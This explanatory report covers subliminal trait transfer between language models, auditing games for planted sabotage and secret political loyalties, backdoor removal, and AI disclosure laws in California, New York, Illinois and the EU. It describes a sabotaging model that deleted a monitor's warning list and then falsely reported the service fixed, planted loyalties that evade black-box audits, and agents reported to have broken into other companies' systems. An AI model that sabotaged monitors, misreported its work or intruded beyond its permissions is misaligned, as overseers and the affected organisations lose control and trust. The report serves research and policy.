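The comparison with compilers is imperfect because a compiler copies its hidden features exactly, whereas training is noisy and a trait may weaken or vanish. But this noise also rules out the best-known defence against a compromised compiler. David Wheeler showed in 2005 that programmers can compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the source code again, and check that the final program matches the suspect one bit for bit. Two AI training runs seldom match, even without tampering. An inspector could use an unrelated model to help train a second successor, at considerable cost, but could then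 compare only how the two successors behaved.

### A fondness for owls

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called "subliminal learning".

1. They instructed a model, the "teacher", to love owls.
2. They asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything else.
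3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the control. One control was a student that learned from the numbers of a teacher with no favourite animal, which shows that training on numbers does not by itself create a preference for owls. Harmful traits also passed to students, and the article's title quotes one student's advice about a husband.

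The original team found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, meaning the same starting weights, but generally not when they had different ones. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let both models start with weights θ, and let the teacher's preference be a small change Δ, so that the teacher's weights are θ + Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how outputs on the number task respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by

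η × JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step with Δ is η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's preference, and usually moves it closer. The calculation does not determine how far the student will move, and it does not apply if the student starts from different weights.

### How robust the effect is

Later experiments gave conflicting results on how easily traits pass on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that the effect is fragile. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights instead. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model named the wolf in about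 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent when given none. The figure before training was 9 per cent.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They gave student models 25,800 examples from a teacher model that preferred cats, and tuned each training method separately. A student with all its weights retrained named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while one with the smallest possible LoRA addition named it 87 per cent of the time. Retraining all the weights did pass on a preference when the students had far more data, so it gives some protection, but less as the amount of machine-written training data grows.

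Their work also suggests that inspectors should not rely on direct questions. When asked for a favourite animal in one word, many student models answered "Qwen", the model's own name, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in their stories.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether a shared base model is necessary. They used small open models and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The table gives some of their results for the Pythia models. The last column is the median increase in the probability of naming the animal, among only the students that beat every control.

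| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer can occur without a shared base model, but it is usually weak. Exceptions included a 61-point rise in one pair of models with different starting weights and data order.

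Researchers also disagree about which feature of the numbers carries the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that shuffling the numbers in each answer destroys the signal, which would mean that their order matters. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another family. An inspector therefore cannot yet rely on one simple filter to clean the data.

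In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student picked up the teacher's preference even though the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only supplied its own probabilities for each next word. A model that only grades its successor's work might therefore influence it too.

### From one version to the next

The benefits system could pass any hidden aims to its next version if the vendor has the old model label claims that nobody investigated, or write practice cases for the new one. Traits pass on most easily when two models share a base model, as these probably would. Retraining only on caseworkers' findings would avoid this risk, although it could still reinforce old biases.

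A trait passed on by accident may fade over repeated updates. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each update, its chance of surviving 52 updates is 0.9^52, or about 0.4 per cent. At 99 per cent per update, the chance is 59 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates for a governing system, and findings about a preference for owls may not apply to a much more complex trait such as loyalty to a politician.

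A deliberate loyalty might persist, because a loyal model could renew it in every version. But each renewal would give inspectors another chance to find it. If they had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding it in each of 52 weekly updates, they would have a 93 per cent chance of finding it at least once. The chance would be much lower if they repeated the same inadequate test every week, and zero if nobody inspected the updates.

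### What auditors have found

Researchers test inspection methods by planting an aim in a model and challenging auditors to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test with a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in an automatic scorer that rated its answers. The model learned about the supposed flaws from invented documents. One supposed flaw was that the scorer preferred recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

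Four teams then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. The three that had the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, though one team is a small sample and the teams may have differed in skill.

A second game tested the inspections that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. Anthropic uses its Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other agents and assess new models, so a Claude that sabotaged this work could damage its successors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does this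 job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly.

Tossing a coin for each model would do as well one time in 32, but the researcher also found blatant examples of sabotage. In one test, a sabotaging model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It deleted the list of warning signs that the monitor looked for and reported that the service was working again.

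The automated agent flagged most of the incriminating conversations individually, but its overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs because so few conversations barely changed the averages. If ten of 2,000 conversations contain obvious sabotage and each scores 10 instead of 1, the average rises by less than 0.05. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

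The test was easy in one important way, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment and some stated their goal in their private reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that makes only small errors resembling honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. The test was harder in another way, because their harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

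### Models loyal to one politician

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the closest experimental match to a secret loyalty. The researchers trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme and harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views of that kind. Otherwise the models behaved normally. The models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of conversations that met the condition, and in at most one of 100 conversations about another politician.

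The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They used five questioning techniques, and their success depended on what they already knew.

| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that set this loyalty off | 0% |
| Which politician it served | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

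Each zero result is based on 30 answers per model and technique, so the true rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. An auditor who suspects no particular beneficiary could test every plausible one in every plausible situation. With 100 beneficiaries, 100 situations and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations, and the right combination might not be among those tested.

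Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a commercial AI model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. When only a thirty-second was planted, one of the three conversations with the worst rating was, but one would be enough to start an investigation. The method might fail against data that looked as harmless as Cloud's lists of numbers.

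These planted loyalties were unreliable. When an automated auditor was given both the politician's identity and the circumstances, the models showed the loyalty in only 40 to 50 per cent of conversations. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before any such training, so an auditor could also wrongly flag a model that has no planted loyalty.

Models may also behave well only when they recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined whether four commercial models could tell a test from real use, as well as whether they would sabotage safety work in simulated research jobs. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so even a government body does not have equal access to every company's models.

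### Removing what nobody can find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will find. But in 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that planted behaviour can sometimes be removed without being found.

The idea is easiest to see when the correct score is a weighted sum of facts about a claim. Call the claim x and its correct score f(x). Instead of asking the suspect model about x, an inspector chooses random numbers r, asks about x + r and about r alone, and subtracts the second answer from the first:

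f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

The inspector asks the model about two random inputs instead of the original claim, x, and combines the answers. Neither input looks like x, so behaviour triggered by something special about x is unlikely to appear. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of such random inputs, the combined result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, and the inspector can repeat the process with new random numbers. The inspector does not need to know whether anyone tampered with the model.

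The method works only if the correct answers follow a suitably simple pattern. No known formula of this kind determines whether a claimant is honest, let alone what advice an agent should give a minister. Both results also concern particular planted responses, whereas a secret loyalty could affect an agent's behaviour in many different ways.

Developers can instead try to train unwanted behaviour out of a language model. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments in which planted behaviour survived safety training, and training against the behaviour sometimes taught the model to hide it. They also cite a study in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught planted behaviour. It is unclear whether such detectors would work on a model that had learned to evade them.

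### The lack of a documented case

Researchers deliberately built all the loyal and sabotaging models in these tests, and nobody has documented a secret loyalty in a deployed governing system. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely anyone was to find one. Suppose we initially put the chance that a particular system has a secret loyalty at one in 100. If inspectors who would catch a loyalty 90 per cent of the time find nothing, the chance falls to about one in 1,000. If they would catch it only 5 per cent of the time, the chance hardly changes. Outsiders have seldom seen the weights and training data of government systems, so their failure to find a loyalty is weak evidence that none exists.

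The sceptic's better argument is that a program like Robodebt, which averaged people's income, cannot pursue anyone's interests flexibly. An official who wants such a program to favour somebody can change a threshold, which is much easier than training a loyal model. The danger Davidson and colleagues describe comes from AI far more capable than that of 2025.

Commercial software has contained cruder hidden instructions. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. In February 2025, according to news reports, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that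 an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. Neither product governed people as a benefits system does, and a written instruction is much easier to find than a learned loyalty. But both cases show that people in a company will sometimes add such instructions without telling customers.

There is less evidence of dangerous aims that arise by accident. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on unwanted aims in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report, but Anthropic was judging its own models, based partly on its own audits, and has since released more capable ones.

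A secret loyalty is therefore unlikely in most of the scoring programs that governments use today. It is more plausible where a capable agent advises officials and also helps build its own successor. Before buying such an agent, the benefits agency could ask which models wrote its training data, graded its answers and tested it, and whether they all came from the same base model.

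## What the law makes AI developers disclose about internal systems

The benefits agency can ask which models helped build the system it wants to buy, but the vendor may refuse to answer, or may not know because it licensed the model from another company. A government with a large budget might get an answer by threatening to buy elsewhere. Everyone else depends on what the law makes developers disclose. Legislators wrote most of these rules for products, so the rules are hard to apply to a powerful model that a company builds and keeps for its own staff.

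### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the rules of the EU, California and New York with a federal bill, as they stood in January 2026. They found the same three gaps in each.

It is often unclear whether a law covers internal use. Many duties begin when a company "deploys" a model or "places it on the market", and a company that uses a model only for its own research may have done neither. The federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but it would enforce this by banning the release of models whose developers had not complied. The ban would not deter a developer that never meant to release its model.

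The laws also require assessments at fixed moments, although internal systems change constantly. A company can assess one model and then adapt copies of it for several teams, and each copy keeps changing separately. The EU asks developers to reassess a model when its abilities change materially, for instance because it has gained new tools, but the developer decides what is material.

Finally, regulators lack information. They can demand documents only from companies that the law covers, and coverage may depend on facts that only the company knows, such as how much computing power it used. This matters less for the best-known developers, since nobody doubts that OpenAI and Google exceed the thresholds, but regulators still don't know which internal models to ask them about. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, the regulator has its own inspectors on site with live access to monitoring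 data.

Since January, Illinois has passed its own law and the European Commission has gained the power to impose fines. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What California requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

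The revenue test could exempt companies that do not release their models. Safe Superintelligence, for example, plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. If it and its affiliates earned less than $500 million, it would have to report the most serious incidents but would not have to tell the state about its internal models, however capable they were.

A large developer has four duties that affect internal models:

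- It must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.
- The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
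- It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The act does not define "extensively". Suppose ten researchers each direct 1,000 copies of an unreleased model. This is a tiny trial if measured by staff numbers, but it may be the company's largest project if measured by the amount of work done. Kwon and Casper suggest that lawmakers could consider what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work, or limit the total computing power that a company may use to run it. Regulators could check the computing limit more easily, but it might also cover a harmless model that answers millions of routine questions.

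Hardly anything about internal use reaches the public. The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may read them. From 2027 the state will publish yearly overviews of safety incidents and whistleblower reports, but the act does not require one for internal use. The act also lets officials share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature and the federal government, but it does not mention sharing the summaries. A state senator could not learn from any report the act requires how many companies are using unreleased models to build new ones.

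An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. Late amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The new maximum is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company it can apply to.

Nobody routinely checks the summaries, and the act gives no official a right to inspect a model. Companies may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can sue those that do, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to check the summary carefully. But the attorney general first has to suspect that a summary is false, and the office that receives it has no evaluation data to compare it with. The act also doesn't list what a summary must contain. *What Should Frontier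 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds the same fault in the EU's rules.

Even an honest and detailed summary might omit what matters most to the people the system governs. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A system that wrongly stopped payments to all 100,000 of the agency's claimants would not normally qualify. A secret loyalty to the company's chief executive would not qualify either, unless it threatened to cause such an incident.

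### An attack that the law did not cover

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, calls this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

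An agent can break into another company's computers without its developer having to tell California, because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

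A month later OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the act, a considerable change from 2024, when it opposed SB 1047. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The passage Engadget quotes concerns monitoring, but without a legal duty to report intrusions as well, a company that found one by its own agents might not tell the victim.

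Defenders of the act see it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that officials know too little to write detailed rules and that waiting could leave society exposed. The state should therefore trust companies to design their own precautions while public bodies check what they claim. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but at present California has much more of the trust than of the verification. Ziosi accepts that the state must build up its capacity to assess models, get better reports of serious incidents and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

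### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies much of SB 53, including its undefined phrase about extensive internal use, its confidential summaries and its lack of independent verification. Kwon and Casper point out two improvements. Large developers must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows.

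The state learns from registration which companies to question, but not which models they have. The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer with an office in Manhattan could hardly avoid the act, but one that kept its staff and computers outside the state and sold nothing there might.

The shorter deadline would matter only for incidents that meet the definition. OpenAI did not tell Australia about the intrusion into its Medicare statistics service until 10 September 2026. If such an intrusion counted, the New York deadline would have been 14 August and the Californian one 26 August. OpenAI would still have owed the report to a state office in America, and neither deadline requires a company to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered.

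Illinois is the third state with such a law (SB 315). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois goes further by requiring audits from 2028. Auditors could provide the verification that California and New York lack, but much depends on what they are allowed to see. They can confirm that a company has followed its own procedures by reading the framework and interviewing managers. To check whether an internal summary is accurate, they would also need the test results behind it, and perhaps the model itself.

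### Whether EU law reaches a model that nobody sells

The EU's AI Act does not mention internal deployment. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such deployment, but finds the arguments for covering most internal use stronger than those against.

His main argument starts from Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to a company that puts an AI system into service. Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an internal research agent to its staff in Paris seems to be doing this. The Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, and to foreign companies if people in the EU use their system's output. The last rule might cover a model that runs only in California if engineers in Paris use its research.

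These provisions concern AI systems, meaning models together with the software around them. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. They matter most here because the accompanying Code of Practice treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. These rules seem at first to exclude a model that nobody outside the company can obtain.

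Pistillo gets around this by citing Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. It treats a model as placed on the market once the developer has built it into one of the developer's own systems and put that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions before it can do research, so almost every internal research model would be part of such a system. The Commission's guidelines also support his argument, because their examples of placing a model on the market include using one for internal processes.

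A developer could answer that a recital may explain an article but cannot change it. Pistillo uses this rule to reject a broad research exemption that Recital 109 seems to offer, so he can't easily object to applying it to Recital 97. He could reply that Recital 97 only clarifies a term that the articles define loosely. He also points out that if internal general-purpose models and the systems containing them fell outside the Act, it would oddly regulate a company's weaker internal systems and exempt its most powerful ones.

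Recital 97 also lifts the duties for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps staff book their holidays would qualify, but one that designs and trains the company's next product probably would not, because the product depends on its work.

### The research exemptions

Two research exemptions are the main obstacles to Pistillo's reading. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before its developer puts it into service or on the market. A company might argue that whatever its internal model does is part of developing the next one. Pistillo replies that the exemption covers work on a model only until that model is deployed, so it covers the company's work on the new model but not the old model, which is already in service. This reply seems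 right, since otherwise a company could avoid the Act indefinitely by always having another model in development.

Article 2(6) is harder to interpret because it exempts systems and models that a company has developed and put into service solely for "scientific research and development", which the Act does not define. Recital 25 contrasts this with "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers after deployment. Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research may involve a full-scale factory.

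By analogy, a small model that researchers made deceptive in order to study deception would be exempt, but a system that searched for cheaper ways to train commercial models would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy is weak in places. The Large Hadron Collider is used for purely scientific work on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research. A discovery about how neural networks learn may also begin as science and be used in a product the following year.

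The "or" in the exemption for "AI systems or AI models" creates another difficulty. A company could build a general-purpose model into a system designed only for scientific research and claim that the system was exempt even though the model was not. The Act doesn't settle whether that claim would succeed.

Kwon and Casper also conclude that the Act covers most internal use, but they cite an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis for this, so their agreement adds little independent support. They then say that regulators would mainly receive a company's general safety framework for internal models, because the detailed "Model Report" is due only when the model is placed on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their first conclusion, because if an internal research model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, its developer should owe the Model Report too.

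### What the Commission can demand

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, ask for access to its source code, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion of revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can ask for documents without announcing the request, so outsiders may not hear about the first uses of these powers.

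The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Others have to show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

The table compares the three regimes whose terms on internal models are the most detailed.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | Large developers active in the state | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 calculations |
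| Does internal use count? | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Yes, with the same gap | Disputed |
| What the government learns about internal models | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The same | The safety framework, and a detailed report if the model counts as on the market |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
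| How often | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Every three months | At set stages, and after material changes |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who verifies it | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | The Commission, if it decides to investigate |
| What the public sees | The framework, and a report on each released model | The same | A summary of the training data, and some safety summaries, for models on the market |

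### Exceptions for defence

A company that works for an army or an intelligence service may have to disclose much less. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. If a police force later used the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act would apply to that use. The exclusion mentions only systems, not models, so a developer that also sold the same general-purpose model to civilian customers would still have duties for the model.

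SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could therefore override California's reporting duties, but only for the information the clause covers. Companies may also redact published documents to protect national security or trade secrets. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

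### Staff who report a concern

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts can also order a company to stop retaliating before the case is over.

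It belongs only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In a secret programme of ten people who all work on making the model more capable, perhaps none would qualify. The late amendments also removed contractors. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. That law helps them less when a danger is not illegal, and such dangers most worried the current and former staff who signed the 2024 open letter.

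Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly and share the reports quarterly with its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. An employee who suspected the chief executive of planting a secret loyalty could therefore reach the rest of the board. But she would have to connect her suspicion to a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, which may be difficult even if she is right.

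The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Kwon and Casper, although New York's general labour law protects workers who report illegal or dangerous conduct. EU law covers more people. Its whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press, but generally only if the authorities have failed to act, the danger is imminent, or reporting to the authorities would be futile or risky. A researcher in Paris may therefore be freer to speak than a colleague in San Francisco who works on the same model, provided that the AI Act covers that model.

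### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to news reports, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

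If a company allowed it, an external auditor could learn more about its internal models than any American state now does. But the company could limit or end the audit without breaking the law. The accord could still matter indirectly, because reporters and shareholders can ask for the result of an audit that a company has publicly promised. A false answer might expose the company to a claim for deceiving investors or customers.

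### A model that builds its successor

Suppose a company has $2 billion in revenue and offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris. On 1 January 2027 it begins training model A, its first model to exceed 10^26 calculations. On 1 April its staff in all three cities start using A for research, and A does most of the design and training of model B. The company never releases A. On 1 October it sells B to a government, which will use it to assess benefit claims. Nothing goes wrong that is serious enough to count as an incident.

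| Regime | First duty to tell an outsider | When | Who might learn that A built B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Register as a developer | Before it develops A in New York | The state, if a later summary mentions it |
| California | Publish a safety framework | 1 January, when training of A begins | The state, if a later summary mentions it |
| EU, if internal use counts | Notify the Commission that A will exceed 10^25 calculations | Within two weeks of knowing this, so by mid-January at the latest | The Commission, from the report on A |
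| EU, if internal use does not count | Give the same notice about B | Within two weeks of knowing that B will exceed the limit | The Commission, if it asks how the company trained B |
| Illinois (audits only) | Admit an auditor | 2028 | The auditor, if the audit covers how B came about |
| White House accord | None | Never | An auditor, if the company keeps its promise |

New York's duty may come first, but it requires the company to disclose only that it exists and develops frontier models. California's public framework describes the company's general procedures and does not have to mention A. If the company assesses A when staff start using it, the state would receive the first summary about 1 July, three months after A started working on B. That delay could easily be too long for a typical internal model, since Pistillo cites a METR finding that companies' best internal models were on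 average about two months ahead of their public ones. A company could build, use and release a model before the first summary was due.

In the United States, the company would first have to tell the public about a particular model on 1 October, when California requires a report on B. The report must include B's languages, its intended uses and summaries of its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to name the models that helped to build B. The public might learn more if the company also sold B in the EU, where developers must publish a summary of their training data and the official template has a section on AI-generated data. That summary could be the public's first sign that A existed if A wrote some of B's training data, but it might not mention A if A only designed the experiments and wrote the code.

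Small changes to the story would reduce disclosure further. California does not count supplying a model mainly for evaluation as deployment, so the buyer could try out B for months before any public report was due. If the buyer were an American intelligence agency, the contract might override some of the state's rules. If the company sold nothing and used B to build model C, California would receive additional confidential summaries, but the public might never learn about any of the three models.

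The benefits agency, which is about to give B power over 100,000 people, can read the public report, but none of the American laws requires the company to tell its customer about A. The EU's rules on high-risk systems would add duties for benefits software, but they do not apply until December 2027, two months after the sale. Until then, the agency's best protection is a contract that requires the company to disclose how it built B and lets the agency cancel the purchase if that disclosure proves false.

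## Checking a secret system without publishing it

A contract that punishes false disclosures protects the benefits agency only if someone can detect them. Publishing the core algorithm would let anyone check it, but it would also give the system to competitors, cheats and thieves. The table orders the options by how much information outsiders get.

| What outsiders get | What a forum can then do | Main risk |
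|---|---|---|
| The fact that a secret exists | Ask a question | Thieves and rivals learn where to look |
| A public summary | Hear an explanation, and quote it back later | People may trust a claim that nobody has checked |
| A confidential report to a regulator | Question the explanation in detail | The report may leak, and the public must trust the regulator |
| An inspection on the company's premises | Check the explanation against the evidence | Inspectors may depend on the company for access |
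| The whole core algorithm | Test the system without asking anyone | Nobody can undo copying, misuse or gaming |

None of these options creates consequences, the last step of accountability. To impose them, a forum still needs legal powers, control of a budget, or the attention of voters and customers.

### Admitting that a secret exists

Pozen argues that governments can often make a secret shallower without revealing its contents. One reform he proposes is "second-order disclosure", in which a government reveals that it is withholding something, but not the thing itself. American courts already require a version of this. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal agency that withholds documents in a freedom-of-information lawsuit usually has to list them and justify withholding each one. Agencies can sometimes avoid this with a "Glomar response", which neither confirms nor denies that the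 documents exist.

An AI developer could publish a similar list of its internal models. It might disclose that an unreleased model has been doing AI research since April and writes code better than any product on sale, and that the company is withholding the test results as trade secrets. A legislator who read this could ask who had approved the model's use. The benefits agency could add a sentence to its letters saying that software scored the claim and that the vendor replaces the software every week. Claimants who had lost a challenge would then have a reason to try again.

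The list would attract some thieves, but a company could reduce this risk by leaving out details such as where it keeps the model.

Outsiders cannot tell from a list what is missing, but employees can. An engineer who works on an unlisted model could report the omission without revealing trade secrets about how the model works or having to persuade anyone that it was dangerous.

### What a report on internal models could contain

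California and New York require confidential summaries about internal models but do not specify what the summaries must contain. Charnock and colleagues propose questions that a developer could answer partly in public and partly in confidence. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can also buy it. A list of unreleased models would miss a public model that the company was using to help train its successor.

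The table gives two sample questions from each of their four categories.

| Category | Sample questions | What a developer may fear | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models score on public tests of AI research skills? What share of the computing for in-house AI use goes to them? | Rivals could infer its strategy and speed up their own research | Publish rounded figures, and give details to auditors and regulators |
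| Usage | What tasks do the models do? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Rivals could copy its methods, and critics could object to light supervision | Publish a general description, and show the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety measures | What monitoring and controls does the company use? How has it tried to defeat them? | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could learn to evade the controls | Publish redacted accounts, and send the rest through secure channels |
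| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Roughly how many staff have access, and how senior are they? | The answers could reveal weak procedures | Publish a summary, and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

Charnock and colleagues treat safety information differently depending on who could exploit it. An attacker gains little from learning that a company trains its model to follow written principles, but could gain a lot from learning exactly what its monitoring software looks for. The company could therefore publish the principles and show the monitoring software only to auditors.

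A confidential report spares a company bad publicity, but the company may still be embarrassed if the regulator finds its practices inadequate. Charnock and colleagues accept this, and warn that a company that expects to publish its weaknesses may look for fewer of them. That risk is a good reason to keep some findings confidential, at least until the company has fixed the problems.

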